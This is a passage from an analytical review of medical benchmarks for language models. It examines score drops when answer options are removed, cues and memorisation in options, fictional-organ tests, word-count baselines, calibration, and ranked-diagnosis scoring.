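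Their data also allow a rough check on the idea that options help by ruling out other answers. Of about 30,900 free-text answers, 3,892 matched the correct option word for word, while only 482 matched a distractor. About half of the answers were wrong. If the wrong answers had usually named a distractor, the two counts would be much closer. Most wrong answers therefore probably named something not on the list, which the options would have ruled out.

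*The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. The study used 162 clinical scenarios from MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark whose questions have up to ten options. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, scored 86.4% with options and 80.9% without. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 90.7% with options and 88.9% without, a difference of only three scenarios.

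Some small models in the ReMedQA study by Cocchieri and colleagues scored higher without answer options than with them. Llama3-Med42-8B, a medical version of an open Meta model, scored about 72% without options and 65% with them. The large models still did slightly better with options. GPT-5-mini scored about 91% with options and 86% without.

### Results for the same model in different studies

If the models alone caused these differences, a given model would lose roughly the same amount in each study. It doesn't:

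| Model | Study and questions | With options | Without options | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Nananukul and Kejriwal, three datasets | 78.8% | 38.8% | −40 |
| MedGemma 4B | Cocchieri and colleagues, three datasets | about 65% | about 70% | about +5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Nananukul and Kejriwal, three datasets | 84.0% | 56.8% | −27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cocchieri and colleagues, three datasets | about 87% | about 83% | about −4 |
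| MedGemma 27B | Nananukul and Kejriwal, MedQA | 92.0% | 56.1% | −36 |
| MedGemma 27B | Fang and colleagues, MedQA cases | 75.3% | 64.2% | −11 |
| GPT-5-mini | Fang and colleagues, MedQA cases | 94.4% | 75.0% | −19 |
| GPT-5-mini | Cocchieri and colleagues, three datasets | about 91% | about 86% | about −5 |

Both three-dataset studies used MedQA and MedMCQA, but Nananukul and Kejriwal added MedBullets, while Cocchieri and colleagues added the medical parts of MMLU, an older general benchmark. The different third dataset can't plausibly explain the 45-point difference between their results for MedGemma 4B. Their scores for the model with options also differ by about 14 points, so the marking of free-text answers can't be the only cause.

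### Questions that need their options

Some exam questions make no sense without their answer options. For example, "Which of the following is least likely?" would have countless correct answers. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes converting MedQA into open-ended training questions. The conversion excluded questions that asked for an exception or the least likely option, required a missing image, or could not be answered from the text alone. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) similarly made questions open-ended only if a model could answer them from their text.

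Counting such questions as failures exaggerates the gap. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not describe screening for them. Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 select the questions it could convert and rewrite their final sentences. It rejected roughly 28% of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions, leaving about 3,000.

If the same share of Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedMCQA questions were unanswerable, and the models got all of them wrong, their 40.7% average without options would mean they scored about 57% on the rest, still about 20 points below their 76.3% average with options. Differences between the studies also suggest that screening is part of the explanation. MedMCQA had the largest average gap of the three datasets in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, at 36 points, but the smallest gap in ROUNDS, which used only MedMCQA's questions about diagnosis.

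But this explanation largely fails for MedQA. Cocchieri and colleagues removed only 14 of its 1,273 test questions, yet Nananukul and Kejriwal's models lost an average of 29 points on it.

### Marking near misses

Nananukul and Kejriwal's LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked whether each free-text answer meant the same thing as the answer key, whereas the first judge in ReMedQA matched answers to the options. An answer too vague to match the key on its own may still be closer to it than to any distractor, so showing the judge the options can bring back some of the help that the researchers removed by withholding them from the model.

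The results suggest that the marking procedure matters. Nearly all free-text answers in ReMedQA matched an option, whereas nearly half of the answers in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study were wrong, and most of those seem to have named something outside the list. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so marking one set of answers by both procedures would be a much better test.

Ordinary marking errors are a weaker explanation. The veterinarian who checked 50 of Claude Sonnet 5's decisions agreed with all 25 of its rejections. With so few rejections checked, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%, but correcting errors at that rate would add only about 6 points to the average. The veterinarian saw each verdict and the reason for it before judging, which limits the check. In ROUNDS, the judge was lenient, so stricter marking would widen the gap.

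A model's score also depends on what counts as success. In the fictional case above, the model ranked pulmonary embolism third. A doctor with the same list would probably still test for it, but a marker who counts only the first diagnosis would give the model no credit. In *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, Gjunkshi, Gjunkshi and colleagues (2025) gave two points for a correct first diagnosis and one if the disease appeared only in the differential. They removed the options from ten official USMLE sample questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks. Ten textbook cases can't establish much about a model's accuracy, but this scoring rule is closer to how doctors use a differential.

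### Reasoning effort and model strength

Some models reasoned less when the options were missing. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model from Alibaba, in its reasoning mode for the multiple-choice test. It used about 5,700 tokens per question on that test, counting the prompt, and about 530 without the options. Its score fell by 37 points, the third-largest drop.

The two MedGemma models, which had the largest drops, used only about 180 and 210 tokens per question without options, while every other model used at least 390. These totals include the prompt, so there was room for little more than a bare answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on options, but a simpler explanation, based on the token counts, is that these two models may have answered almost immediately. Cocchieri and colleagues prompted models without built-in reasoning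 to work step by step, and in their study MedGemma 4B did slightly better without options.

GPT-5-mini also lost more points with less reasoning. Without answer options, its score fell by about 19 points on MedQA cases in ROUNDS, at the minimal reasoning setting, and by about 5 points in ReMedQA, at the low setting, which is one step higher. The questions and marking also differed, so reasoning may explain only part of the difference. More reasoning doesn't close the gap in every study, since Qwen 3.7 Plus used nearly 2,000 tokens per question without options and still lost 29 points.

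Stronger models tend to lose less accuracy when the options are removed, but not always. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the larger model from each developer led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. Yet Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of the best models with options, both lost more than the much weaker GPT-OSS-20B. Changes in these gaps are also hard to interpret because scores near 100% leave little room for a strong model to score higher than a weaker one.

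*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports two rounds of testing successive versions of GPT-4 on the same 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam. In the first round, GPT-4 answered 88% correctly with answer options and 68% without them. In the second, it answered 94% and 82%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 12. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it may have been trained on some of the questions between the rounds.

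The same trend appears outside medicine. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared both formats on 850 question-answer pairs about the news. Without options, GPT-4o-mini scored 22 points lower and Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points lower. Changing the grader moved the overall free-response score by about one point, probably because short factual answers are easier to mark than diagnoses.

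### The small gap in Bajwa and colleagues' study

Bajwa and colleagues' test offers up to ten options, which should reduce the gap between choosing a diagnosis and producing one. A longer list makes guessing less useful and is more likely to include the model's preferred wrong answer. If every scenario had ten options, correcting for guessing would lower DeepSeek R1's multiple-choice score from 86.4% to 84.9% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 90.7% to 89.7%. The remaining gaps would be 4 points for DeepSeek R1 and less than 1 point for Gemini 3 Pro.

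Both are reasoning models, and the free-response prompt asked for a differential as well as a diagnosis, which may have encouraged them to consider alternatives. Practising clinicians marked the answers and accepted clear synonyms.

However, the researchers ran both models through Perplexity, an AI search service, and asked them to cite literature, and Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 22.5 references per case. Since MMLU-Pro is public, a search could have found useful discussions of a case or even the question itself. The study is therefore good evidence that a large drop is not inevitable, but weaker evidence of what a model can diagnose without outside help.

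### Frontier models in late 2026

*ClinEdge* (October 2026) tested seven frontier models that can read images and text. It included six difficult real cases both with and without answer options, giving 42 comparisons. The models passed 8 times with options and 12 times without. The result differed between formats in 16 comparisons, of which ten were passes only without options and six were passes only with them.

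The apparent advantage of free response comes from one case of degenerative disease in the neck, which one model passed with options and all seven passed without. On the other five cases, the models passed 7 of 35 attempts with options and 5 of 35 without. The format may not have caused the 16 changed verdicts, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Six cases, chosen because they are hard for models, can't show whether the gap has closed more generally.

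GPT-5.6 Luna's result is more informative about ordinary exam questions because it covers 2,576 of them, but that model is no longer at the frontier. None of these experiments tests the strongest models of late 2026 on the same large set of questions with and without options. Those models score about 97% on MedQA, but a high score doesn't show how well they would do without options. GPT-5-mini scored 94.4% on MedQA cases with options and 19 points lower without them.

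### Cueing in human exams

Medical educators use the term "cueing" for the effect of answer options on a test-taker. Cueing is positive when the options lead someone to a correct answer they would not have produced alone, and negative when a wrong option draws them away from a correct answer they would otherwise have given. Negative cueing may have outweighed positive cueing for the small models in ReMedQA that did better without options.

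Exam writers know about the problem. *Prompting the Question*, a study of exam questions written by ChatGPT, notes that the item-writing guide of the National Board of Medical Examiners emphasises avoiding cueing. Careful writing can remove hints and make the distractors more plausible, but test-takers still have the advantage of knowing that the correct answer is listed.

The 22-point human drop that Singh and colleagues reported gives some idea of how large this advantage can be. It is also the best evidence that a model's drop doesn't prove a lack of medical knowledge, since people lose points too. But the models in that study lost 17 points more than people did, so equal multiple-choice scores would have hidden a difference in free response. Newer models may not show this extra loss. The 20-point drop in ROUNDS is close to the human figure, but the questions and marking procedure were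 different, and no people took that test.

This also affects comparisons between models and doctors. Nananukul and Kejriwal list an expert score of 87% on MedQA, while their models averaged 59% on it without options. Comparing these scores directly would be misleading, because the experts had options to choose from and would probably also score lower without them.

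## Answering from clues in the options and familiar question patterns

A model can choose the correct option without working out what is wrong with the patient. It may recognise the question from its training data, notice that one option looks more like an answer than the others, or link a finding to the disease most often mentioned with it in writing. Researchers test for this mainly by hiding the question, removing the correct option, changing the question's form, or writing questions about fictional medicine. The results show that such clues raise scores, but that strong models could not score as highly as they do from the options alone.

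### Hiding the question

A model that needs the case should do no better than chance when it sees only the answer options. Singh and colleagues tested this by masking increasing amounts of each FreeMedQA question until no text remained. GPT-4o still chose the correct option 37.34% of the time, against 25% by chance. The three models in the study averaged 6.70 points above chance, so GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B averaged about 4 points above it.

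Newer models do better than older ones at answering from the options alone. Cocchieri and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B only the answer options from ReMedQA. The three models scored 39–44% on MedQA, 37–41% on MedMCQA and 48–52% on the medical parts of MMLU. GPT-5-mini had the highest MedQA score, 44%, which is what a test-taker would get by knowing the answers to a quarter of the questions and guessing at random on the rest.

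Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that the models pick up on shared wording, style and the position of the answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* cites earlier work in which models sometimes inferred a plausible question from the options.

However, some of the information in the options is legitimate medical knowledge. In the MedQA item about the man with painful urination, the options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. Chlamydia is by far the most common of the four in the United States, so it is a sensible choice even with the case hidden. A test-taker with no findings can still rank the candidates by their prior probabilities, the P(d) term in Bayes' rule, as a doctor who knew nothing about the patient would.

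Diseases appear at different rates in exams than in clinics. Question writers favor rare diseases with distinctive signs, and a model may have learned which diagnoses tend to be correct in exams. Testing the model on the answer options alone can't distinguish this from knowledge of how common diseases are among patients.

A model that scores above chance from the options alone may still use the case when it has one. Across the three datasets, GPT-5-mini averaged about 46% from the options alone and about 91% with the full question. The gain of about 45 points must come from the question's text, whether the model reasons about it or recognises it. But a single correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the case, since it would have chosen the right option without the case nearly half the time.

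### Removing the correct option

A model that works out the answer for itself should notice when that answer is missing. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the results and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. In March and April 2025, six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step:

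| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops in accuracy. The sample is small, and DeepSeek-R1's drop was only six questions. All six models are now old. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* noted at the time that newer reasoning models might do better.

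Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. But the replacement also changes the task, because to choose "None of the other answers", the test-taker has to judge whether the best remaining option is good enough, not just which option is best.

In the earlier fictional example, 38 of the 60 men with a negative urine culture had chlamydia, 4 had a bladder infection and 18 had something else. Suppose a question leaves out chlamydia and offers only "bladder infection" and "none of the other answers". The second option is right for 56 of the 60 men, but a model that just picks the best named disease will choose bladder infection. This is a weakness for differential diagnosis, because a doctor has to notice when nothing on the list fits. But this mistake doesn't show that the model answered the original question by matching patterns.

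The test also measures a model's willingness to choose an unusual option. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* made a similar replacement, along with two changes that required models to select every correct answer or statement. Across the three changes, the best of its 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on English versions of the exams and 31 on Polish ones. One small medical model, MediPhi, gained almost 4 points on the Polish exams, which the paper traces to its habit of choosing "None of the answers is correct".

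*Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, December 2025) included the same kind of test in a broader study. It examined three assumptions behind exam benchmarks: that test-takers apply knowledge instead of reciting memorised answers, give the same answer when the form of a question changes, and can recognise when no option is right. The study tested eight models, including OpenAI's o1, on samples of questions they had already answered correctly.

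To test the third assumption, the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the above". All the models often failed to choose it. In a second version, the researchers removed this option and told the models to reply "none of the above" if no listed answer was correct. Most models did so less than 40% of the time.

No doctors answered the altered questions in either study, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to models. Wen and colleagues expect that people would also become inconsistent if an exam added "none of the above" while keeping the correct answer, because students learn strategies for that option. They still expect people to do well on most of the tests in their study.

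A result from September 2026 suggests that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared a model called Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The test included MetaMedQA, a modified version of MedQA in which every question also offers "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the 1,096 ordinary questions correctly, but it chose "None of the above" for only 73.9% of the 115 questions where that was the correct answer.

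The two percentages come from different questions, so the 21-point gap isn't directly comparable to the drops in Bedi and colleagues' study. The high score on ordinary questions shows that the extra options alone caused the model little difficulty. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho accepted the answer keys as published, and some of the model's 30 misses may have been defensible. In Bedi and colleagues' sample, 32 of the 100 altered questions failed the clinician's check, probably often because another option became acceptable once the best one was removed.

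### Seven versions of the same question

Cocchieri and colleagues built ReMedQA to find out whether models keep their answers when the form of a question changes but its medical content doesn't. One of their examples asks which step a beating heart muscle cell most directly needs in order to relax. The options are (A) influx of sodium ions, (B) influx of calcium ions from a store inside the cell, (C) efflux of calcium ions and (D) influx of calcium ions from outside the cell. The correct answer is C. Each question has seven versions:

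| Version | Change | Correct response in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | C |
| Fixed position | The correct option moves to D | D |
| No labels | The letters disappear | "Efflux of calcium ions" |
| Roman numerals | I–IV replace A–D | III |
| Select incorrect | The model must choose all the wrong options | A, B and D |
| None provided | "None of the provided options" replaces the correct option | C |
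| Open-ended | All the options disappear | Calcium efflux, in the model's own words |

They then calculated two measures. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions, and ReCon is the share for which it gives the same underlying answer in all seven, right or wrong:

ReAcc = (questions answered correctly in all 7 versions) / (all questions)

ReCon = (questions given the same answer in all 7 versions) / (all questions)

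A model that always chose calcium influx from outside the cell would count towards ReCon but not ReAcc. One that was right six times and wrong once would count towards neither. The results below are averages over the three datasets, and accuracy is the average over the seven versions:

| Model | Accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
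| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 58.0% | 12.9% | 19.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that high accuracy hides low reliability, which is hard to dispute for small models. MedGemma 4B gave the right answer about half the time, but it answered all seven versions correctly for only about one question in thirty. Medical training didn't consistently help. Of the three medical models in the study, only Llama3-Med42-8B had a higher ReAcc than the general model it came from.

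One version of the questions explains most of the shortfall in GPT-5-mini's ReAcc, so the score is less alarming than it looks. The model scored about 64% when "None of the provided options" was the correct answer, against 81–91% on each of the other six versions. ReAcc counts a question only if the model answers all seven versions correctly, so it could not have exceeded about 64%. When GPT-5-mini got a question right in this version, it also got it right in all the others about nine times in ten.

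The version with no correct option may also contain faulty questions. ReMedQA applied the replacement to every question that could be made open-ended, but when a clinician checked Bedi and colleagues' altered questions, a third failed. If the same share of ReMedQA's questions still had a defensible answer among the remaining options, a perfect test-taker would score only about 68% on this version. The one-third figure comes from 100 MedQA questions and may not hold for the other datasets, but it is a good reason not to treat all of GPT-5-mini's misses as failures of reasoning.

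The study also ran each version only once, with limited reasoning effort for the models that reason. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the study did not measure how often this happens. Some of the inconsistency may therefore be unrelated to the changes in form.

Wen and colleagues tested their first two assumptions similarly, by shuffling the options and, in another test, adding options from other MedQA questions to make 26. Large models mostly kept their correct answers when the options moved, though some were less consistent with 26 options. Small models changed their answers much more often. Wen and colleagues attributed this to memorised answers, but a preference for certain letters or positions could have the same effect. The small models also did much better when asked whether a stated answer was true, which suggests that these models had some of the necessary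 knowledge.

In the true-or-false test, removing the other options made the reasoning models o1 and QwQ much less consistent at recognising correct answers. This may be partly because whether a diagnosis is "the most likely" depends on which alternatives it is compared with.

The way a question is presented can lower a score as well as raise it. An earlier version of the Polish study's benchmark gave models a sample answer to show the required format, and some models tended to copy it. With a simpler instruction and, where possible, output restricted to valid answers, the medical model Meditron3-70B's score rose from 16.8% to 55.8% on the same exams, while the score of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, hardly changed.

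### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) uses fictional medicine, whose facts no model can have learned, to separate knowledge from exam technique. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The models then wrote 488 four-option questions from the textbooks, in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and translated them into French.

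The models tested saw the questions but not the textbooks, and averaged 63.8%. Two physicians, also without the textbooks, answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27% each, about what blind guessing would give. They reported that they had to guess because the questions depended so heavily on invented terms and facts.

Since the models couldn't have had any information about the Glianorex, they must have used clues in the questions and options. To look for these clues, Griot and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the questions with and without their stems, compared the lengths of the options it chose with those of the others, and read samples of its reasoning. They report that models often relied on shallow cues, test-taking strategies and made-up facts.

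Two medical models outscored their general base model in English but not in French. Medical training can't have taught them about a fictional organ, so the English gain probably came from practice with English exam questions. One of the two, Meerkat-7B, was trained only on multiple-choice questions.

The main weakness of the test is that language models wrote the questions. A model that takes the correct option from a textbook passage and makes up three distractors may leave clues, such as a longer or more specific correct answer, that an experienced exam writer would remove. Two physicians rated the quality of the questions at almost 7 out of 7, but their own scores suggest that they didn't notice such clues. The 63.8% therefore shows how well a model can score by using clues in these questions, and the figure for MedQA could be much lower.

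The models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier. The September 2026 test of GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA gives some idea of how a newer model responds, because the benchmark includes 100 questions about a fictional organ, with "I don't know or cannot answer" as the correct option. GPT-6 Sol chose that option for only 14 of the 162 questions where it was correct, so it must have chosen something else for at least 86 of the 100 about the organ. The test gave no warning that some questions might be unanswerable.

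### Diagnosis by counting words

Even a model that uses the case may do so in a shallow way. Jia and colleagues tested how far simple word associations can go on the 719 diagnostic questions they selected from MedQA. Their program works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out five short findings from the case, such as "double vision", and marks each as present or absent. It plays no part in choosing the diagnosis.
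2. The program searches a huge collection of text. It counts how often each candidate diagnosis *d* appears, C(d), and how often it appears near each finding *x*, C(d, x).
3. It uses these counts to score each candidate, and chooses the one with the highest score.

The score is a version of Bayes' rule:

score(d) = C(d)/N × C(d, x₁)/C(d) × C(d, x₂)/C(d) × …

N is the size of the text collection. The first term stands in for the prior probability, P(d), and each later term stands in for the probability of a finding in someone with the disease. The program adds a tiny amount to each count so that a zero count doesn't make the whole score zero. Multiplying the terms treats the findings as independent once the diagnosis is known. The score leaves out findings that the patient doesn't have.

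In one example, a 35-year-old woman has double vision, a drooping eyelid and weakness that gets worse with exercise. The candidates include amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and polymyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease. ALS appears near "muscle weakness" 16,886 times and polymyositis 13,024 times. But ALS appears almost six times as often overall, so the ratio C(d, x)/C(d) is 5% for ALS and 22% for polymyositis, and muscle weakness supports polymyositis more strongly. Using all the findings, the program correctly ranks myasthenia gravis first.

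Jia and colleagues compared the program with two language models, using text that matched each model's training data as closely as possible. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%:

| Text collection | Word-counting program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma, the training text of OLMo | 46.7% | OLMo 7B: 44.1% |
| RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training text | 44.5% | LLaMA 65B: 47.0% |

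The word-counting program answered almost half of these questions correctly with no understanding of disease. The models' similar scores don't mean that they were also counting words. If they had been, they would have answered mostly the same questions correctly as the program, but OLMo and the program were both right on 24.8% of the questions, only slightly above the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated.

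The program also performs a crude form of legitimate diagnosis, since it weighs findings against base rates. Its main limitation is that it leaves out relevant evidence. In the chlamydia item, it would leave out the negative findings that count against syphilis and lupus. It also can't use the order in which symptoms appeared unless an extracted phrase mentions it.

OLMo 7B and LLaMA 65B were weak even by 2024 standards. In September 2026, the two best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study each answered 94.7% of MedQA questions correctly. Simple word counts, which reach 47% on MedQA's diagnostic questions, can't explain those scores.

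### Memorised test questions

MedQA has been public since 2020, so its questions and answers may be in the training data of any recent model. Because developers rarely publish that data, researchers have to look for indirect signs of memorisation.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models only the options from 2,576 questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. An LLM judge decided whether each attempt matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model on 9.3%.

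Whether a model can reconstruct a question from its options doesn't prove whether it has seen the question before. Distinctive options can reveal what an unseen question was about, and a model may fail to reconstruct a question it has seen. The accepted reconstructions contained on average only 18.5% of the original question's words, with rarer words counting for more, so most were far from word-for-word copies.

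The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could and couldn't reconstruct. With options, the models averaged 88.4% on the first group and 81.0% on the second. Without options, the averages were 62.9% and 48.4%. Easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct, which could explain some of this difference.

Even if familiarity explained all of the 7.4-point difference with options, a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions would lose only about 2 points overall if its accuracy on them fell to the level of the rest. Results on the questions that each developer's larger model answered correctly and its smaller model did not also suggest that memorisation isn't the explanation. The share of these questions that the larger models could reconstruct was, on average, 6.5 percentage points lower than their share of the questions in general.

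The Polish study used a quiz-based method to estimate how many questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 exams each of six models had seen. Some of the models were released before the 2026 exam was written, so memorisation should produce lower estimates for that year, but there was no clear fall. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimates were 17.5–18% for 2015 and 13.5–18% for 2026. That model came out in 2024 and can't have seen the 2026 exam, so its 2026 detections are false positives, and most of those for the older exams may be too.

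## One correct answer and clinical uncertainty

Even if a model has never seen the questions and uses no clues in the options, its score still depends on an answer key that names one diagnosis for each patient. Doctors often have to act before they know which diagnosis is right, and a single answer leaves out much of what they have to weigh when they do.

### A patient with chest pain

Merck Manuals' online teaching case *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man* describes a patient in no apparent distress, with a pulse of 76, blood pressure of 162/86 and clear lungs. Readers then choose which diagnoses "cannot be excluded at this time" and may select more than one. A typical exam question would accept only one answer, the most likely diagnosis.

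Suppose a doctor examines this man and assigns these fictional probabilities: acid reflux 50%, a strained muscle 20%, a heart attack 15%, a torn aorta 1% and everything else 14%. The answer key would list only reflux, leaving out three things.

Several diagnoses fit the evidence. A test-taker who answers "heart attack" gets no credit, although nothing found so far excludes one.

Doctors sometimes can't confirm the cause of chest pain even after a full evaluation, according to Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain*. If a man's tests for a heart attack are negative and his pain fades over a week while he takes antacids, he may have had reflux or a strained muscle. An exam question needs one correct answer, so its writer has to add a finding that identifies the cause or choose a different patient.

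A doctor may need to act on a less likely diagnosis first. Suppose a man has a 50% chance of reflux and a 15% chance of a heart attack, and missing a heart attack does 100 times as much harm as missing reflux. The expected harm is then 0.15 × 100 = 15 for missing the heart attack and 0.50 × 1 = 0.5 for missing reflux. The doctor therefore orders an ECG and a blood test for heart damage before treating reflux. A model that would order these tests and a model that would send the man home with antacids both get full marks for answering "reflux".

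### Confidence and the Brier score

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a model is. Suppose two models each diagnose 100 patients and get 80 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every diagnosis, and Model B assigns 99%. Their accuracy is identical, but a doctor who trusted Model B's confidence would be almost certain of 20 wrong diagnoses.

The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and what turned out to be true:

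Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, cᵢ is the confidence in answer *i* as a fraction, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

| Model | From the 80 right answers | From the 20 wrong answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 80%) | 0.80 × (0.80 − 1)² = 0.032 | 0.20 × (0.80 − 0)² = 0.128 | 0.160 |
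| B (always 99%) | 0.80 × (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001 | 0.20 × (0.99 − 0)² = 0.196 | 0.196 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because it states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. But its confidence can't help a doctor decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every patient. A hypothetical Model C also gets 80 of 100 patients right. It states 98% confidence for 50 patients and gets 49 of them right, then states 62% for the other 50 and gets 31 right. Model C is calibrated too, and its Brier score is 0.128. A doctor could accept the first 50 answers, expecting one mistake, and check the rest.

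### Deciding which answers a doctor should check

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested in September 2026 whether a model's probabilities are good enough for this. Jev, one of their two models, writes no text and only assigns a probability to each listed option. GPT-6 Sol wrote down its own probability for each option. Besides MetaMedQA, they used DiagnosisArena-MCQ, a set of 915 difficult published cases with four candidate diagnoses each. The GPT-6 Sol figures are for medium reasoning effort:

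| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Share of answers with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | Jev | 74.8% | 81.1% | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| MetaMedQA | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 97.3% | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| DiagnosisArena-MCQ | Jev | 59.8% | 69.9% | 17.3% | 75.9% |
| DiagnosisArena-MCQ | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 90.8% | 71.1% | 91.1% |

Both models were overconfident on both sets. GPT-6 Sol looks especially overconfident on MetaMedQA, where it stated at least 90% confidence in 180 of its 237 wrong answers. However, 148 of the 237 were on the unanswerable questions, which it was not warned about. At least 91 of the 180 confident errors were therefore on those questions, so the model was probably much less overconfident on ordinary ones.

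The DiagnosisArena cases are closer to the decision a doctor would face. Suppose a doctor accepted every answer in which GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence and checked the rest. The doctor would accept about 651 answers, of which 58 would be wrong, and check 264, of which about 103 would be wrong. The probabilities are useful, since the error rate is 9% among the accepted answers and 39% among the checked ones. But the doctor would still accept more than a third of the model's mistakes.

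Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve this sorting. On MetaMedQA, Jev's stated probabilities were closer to its accuracy than GPT-6 Sol's. Yet when each model's threshold was set to accept its answers to about half of the questions, both models were right on about 94% of those. A hospital can compensate for a model's overconfidence by raising the threshold, provided that the model's right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Jev did not meet this condition on DiagnosisArena, where even the most confident sixth of its answers were wrong about a quarter of the time, so no threshold would have helped much.

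A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. Ordinary accuracy scoring discourages this because, with four options, a blind guess averages 0.25 points and an abstention scores zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. Subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove the incentive to guess blindly, since a blind guess would then average 0.25 − 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.

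How often a model reports uncertainty also depends on the prompt. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite earlier work in which GPT-4o, now an old model, chose "I don't know" on 3.7% of the unanswerable MetaMedQA questions with a basic prompt and on 44–52% with prompts that warned about them. But a missing warning can't explain every failure. They also used PubMedQA, where models read a research abstract and answer a question with "yes", "no" or "maybe". The prompt explained that "maybe" meant inconclusive evidence, but GPT-6 Sol chose it for only about a quarter of the 55 questions where it was the correct answer. A doctor without enough evidence to answer would often look for more, which neither test allowed.

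### Ranked lists and top-k accuracy

Asking the model for a ranked list of diagnoses is one way to give credit for a differential without writing a new answer key. Top-*k* accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the model's first *k* answers, so ordinary accuracy is top-1 accuracy. In the earlier fictional case of a clot in the lung, the model ranked the correct diagnosis third, so the case would count as incorrect under top-1 accuracy but correct under top-3.

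However, top-k accuracy doesn't assess the other diagnoses on the list. If the man with chest pain turns out to have reflux, "reflux, strained muscle, anxiety" gets full marks even though it omits a heart attack. The score is also the same whether the correct diagnosis is first or third, and it doesn't reflect the probability the model assigns to each diagnosis.

Longer lists of diagnoses also score better. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the Substack writer allenlimd raises this objection to the Bond Score, a scale researchers used to compare an AI model with physicians. The scale gives full credit if the correct diagnosis appears anywhere in the differential, and the study's instructions set no limit on the list's length. A model that lists twenty causes of chest pain for every patient would rarely lose a point, but it would be of little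 use to a doctor deciding which tests to order.

### Base rates in quizzes and journals

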